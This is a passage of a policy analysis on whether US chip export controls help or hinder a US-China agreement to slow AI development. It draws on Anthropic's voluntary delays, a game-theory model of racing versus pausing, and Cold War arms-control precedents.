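Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. Lifland estimates that if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland estimates from his model that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He suspects the model slightly underestimates the effect. The two men are also measuring different things, since six weeks may matter a great deal to Anthropic's position against OpenAI while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

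The present lead is therefore long enough to cover the waiting period, but it does not comfortably cover the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. An agreement could provide the remaining time without shortening the lead, because a six-and-a-half-month lead would stay the same if both countries slowed equally.

### How controls can get in the way of an agreement

The controls may worsen the security dilemma, in which each country's defences frighten the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

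Advanced AI does badly on Jervis's second test and perhaps on both. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's software can find the same flaws in another country's. Chips are no easier to classify, since hospitals and armies can use the same ones. Chinese officials also see an American company proposing that democracies keep the largest lead they can. Amodei regards that lead as time to be careful, but to Beijing it looks like a period when China is vulnerable.

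Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise counts a conflict that might turn nuclear among the three main risks of a race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI.

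A 24-month lead gives American developers more time for safety than a 4-month lead, but it also gives Beijing more reason to act before American AI becomes unbeatable. An attack on Taiwan would also endanger the factories that make most of America's AI chips.

The danger that the controls will provoke China to use force is real but speculative. In four years, China has subsidized its chip industry, restricted rare earths and failed to stop chip smuggling, but it has not responded with force. Chinese leaders would also need to believe that the United States was close to building a decisive AI system, and they have shown little sign of believing this. A more visible effect of the controls is that Chinese officials have become suspicious of American safety proposals.

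Amodei invited that suspicion by making both requests in one essay. He argued for an industry slowdown and also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese state media treated the proposed slowdown as cover for the chip policy. The day after the essay appeared, China's minister of state security accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

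American companies have given Chinese officials other reasons for doubt. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have invoked competition with China to win military contracts, oppose regulation and support export controls, and argues that this has harmed international cooperation. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Amodei doesn't fit this pattern well, since he wants more regulation of his own industry. But Chinese officials who have seen other executives use China this way have little reason to view him differently.

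Washington could reduce some of this distrust by keeping the same list of banned chips but dropping any talk of undermining autocracies from within, a strategy Amodei recommended in January 2026. Beijing would still object to the list, but it would have less reason to think that the real target was the Communist Party's hold on power. Mowshowitz, who supports export controls, doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes.

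However, better language can't solve the problem of what China would gain from a mutual slowdown. If the United States is determined to stay ahead and keep denying China chips, a slowdown would lock China into second place. China would benefit from a lower risk of uncontrollable AI, but it would get much of that benefit if only the American frontrunners slowed down. This objection is much stronger against a slowdown than against a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

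### A model of the race

Game theorists have tried to work out when a state in second place would agree to pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. This is the preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that Sinha used to criticise Amodei's essay. The model has four parameters:

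- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leader is ahead of the other state, which the paper calls the laggard. It combines compute, research progress and economic size, and is zero when the two are equal.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control (C)** falls on both states. A value of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
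- **Uncertainty (σ)** reflects how unsure everyone is that superintelligence is possible. When it is low, even a small lead is nearly decisive.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state improves its chances by racing while the other pauses. But a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state can still win, and would do so without this risk.

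The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

When the leader is pausing, the laggard also pauses only if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

P is the leader's chance of winning, so it rises with the gap. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, values the paper uses, the laggard's threshold is about 1.6 when the two states are equal and approaches 4.2 as the gap grows. A state far behind needs a stronger fear of catastrophe to pause, because pausing leaves it with little chance of winning.

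Restricting the laggard's chips would widen the capability gap, though Roussel and colleagues do not discuss chip controls. Putting a gap of 0.2 into their formulas gives the leader an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | The two states are equal | The leader is ahead by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
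| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |

In the middle row, chip controls make matters worse. Two equal states could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but under the controls the laggard prefers to race. If it pauses along with the leader, it has a 12% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.12. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 38%, and a win is then worth 0.40 on average after allowing for the risk of losing control, so its expected payoff is 0.15.

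In the bottom row, the same controls help. Equally matched states that fear catastrophe this much would still race if each expected the other to race. A leader that is well ahead can pause regardless of what the laggard does, so the laggard need not worry about being the only one to pause, and its expected payoff from racing is only 0.04.

Sinha wrote that Subversion ends when the laggard grows more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. He is right about this, because widening the gap only raises the laggard's threshold for pausing, whereas raising the harm of losing control from 3 to 5 moves both states to a pause. But he overlooks that a gap can make an agreement more stable. Chip controls also limit the damage when the laggard refuses to pause. If the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the laggard's chance of overtaking a pausing leader falls from 38% to 18%, and the overall risk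 of losing control falls from about 6% to 3%.

Offering the loser more can also lead both states to pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold for pausing in the example drops from about 3.6 to 2.2, so both states pause even when the harm from losing control is 3. This supports the part of the entente strategy in which a winning coalition shares the benefits of AI. American officials have suggested the opposite. Sinha notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and that such remarks amount to assuming the winner's advantage is at its maximum.

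The model is too simple to predict what Beijing will do. Each state chooses only once, and the model's gap has no units, so nobody can say whether 0.2 corresponds to 4 months or 24. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its main weakness here is assuming that both states share the same estimate of how bad losing control would be. Beijing might fear it less than Washington does, and chip controls might affect that fear. A Chinese official who believes that American warnings are an excuse for containment will discount even true ones.

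Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, but most of their evidence comes from the West. They cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and new government institutes in Britain and the United States. China did join 27 other countries in signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, but signing committed it to very little.

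Evidence about how much Beijing wants to win an AI race is also mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* claims that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Yet in 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu doesn't speak for his government, but Washington could hardly ignore a plan of that size.

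If fear motivates the country that is behind, sharing credible evidence of danger should be a priority. The incident data that Amodei suggested sharing might persuade Chinese officials in a way that an American essay can't, particularly if their own engineers could reproduce the failures.

### Missile treaties under an embargo

Rivals can sign security agreements while one is denying the other technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies agreed on common lists of banned exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The lists covered weapons and advanced civilian goods, including many computers. The two countries began the SALT arms control talks in 1969 and signed their first agreements in 1972, while the embargo was in force.

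An even clearer case came in 1987. American politicians were furious that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, but Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the INF Treaty that December.

An embargo doesn't rule out arms control, but the history gives less support to the idea that it helps. Nixon relaxed trade restrictions while negotiating SALT. Congress had passed a law more favourable to exports in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement in October 1972, five months after the first SALT agreements. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter tightened controls on technology exports and, in the same few days, asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. In these cases trade and arms control improved or deteriorated together,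 along with the wider relationship. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for keeping restrictions in place, though Gorbachev had his own economic reasons for wanting to cut military spending.

The parallel with AI also fails in several ways. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so the embargo and the treaty covered mostly different things. With AI, Washington is withholding compute, which is also one of the few things an agreement could limit. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably say that the United States has already limited the pace of China's AI development without accepting a limit on its own.

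Amodei offers SALT as a model for limiting AI that improves itself, but SALT came after the United States had lost a large lead. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons through the 1950s and got no limit on missile numbers. By 1972 the two sides were roughly equal, and the first SALT agreement did not require Moscow to accept a permanent second place. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States about 1,050, while the United States had more warheads and bombers.

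While America was ahead, it and the Soviet Union reached only narrower agreements, such as the 1963 hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty, neither of which capped arsenals. If AI follows the same pattern, America and China could agree to ban help with biological weapons or set up an incident hotline while America has a large lead, but a speed limit may have to wait until China has nearly caught up. That would conflict with Amodei's goals, since he wants the speed limit soon and wants China never to catch up.

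China can also retaliate in ways that the Soviet Union couldn't, chiefly by withholding rare earths. According to NDTV, fear of this has made the Trump administration more cautious about cracking down on chip smuggling and punishing companies for distillation. A dispute over chips can therefore spread to other parts of the relationship, including the talks on AI.

### Halting both sides

If neither the American lead nor an agreement that preserves it can provide enough time, both countries could stop developing more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a deal that would cap the size of training runs and put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. The proposal openly gives up the American lead.

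Lifland supports an international slowdown and would reverse Amodei's order of events. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiation failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He places measures to slow China in this fallback plan.

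An early pause would be a more convincing signal than an essay because it would mean giving up part of the American lead. By simple arithmetic, a three-month pause would use up nearly half of a six-and-a-half-month lead. It would also be a gamble, because Chinese leaders might conclude that the danger is real, or they might see an opportunity to overtake the United States, as the laggard does in Subversion.

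Chip controls would still matter if the United States and China agreed to stop training new models. Suppose the leading American companies kept 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones during the halt. If the agreement collapsed, a training run that took an American company 3 months would take a Chinese one 48 months with the same methods. Beijing would therefore have reason to refuse a halt unless inspectors also monitored or shut down the American chips. Controls could still be useful under such an agreement, but their purpose would change from keeping chips out of China to keeping them out of unmonitored data centres in every country, including the United States.

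In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. A halt that both sides could verify would address only the first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since it is unclear how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China.

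Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so he and Lifland disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to do so. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If Amodei is right, tighter chip controls might give developers most of the time they need, even if the controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate. If Lifland is right, no lead that anyone forecasts would be long enough, and a chip policy that made an agreement less likely would lose more time than it gained.
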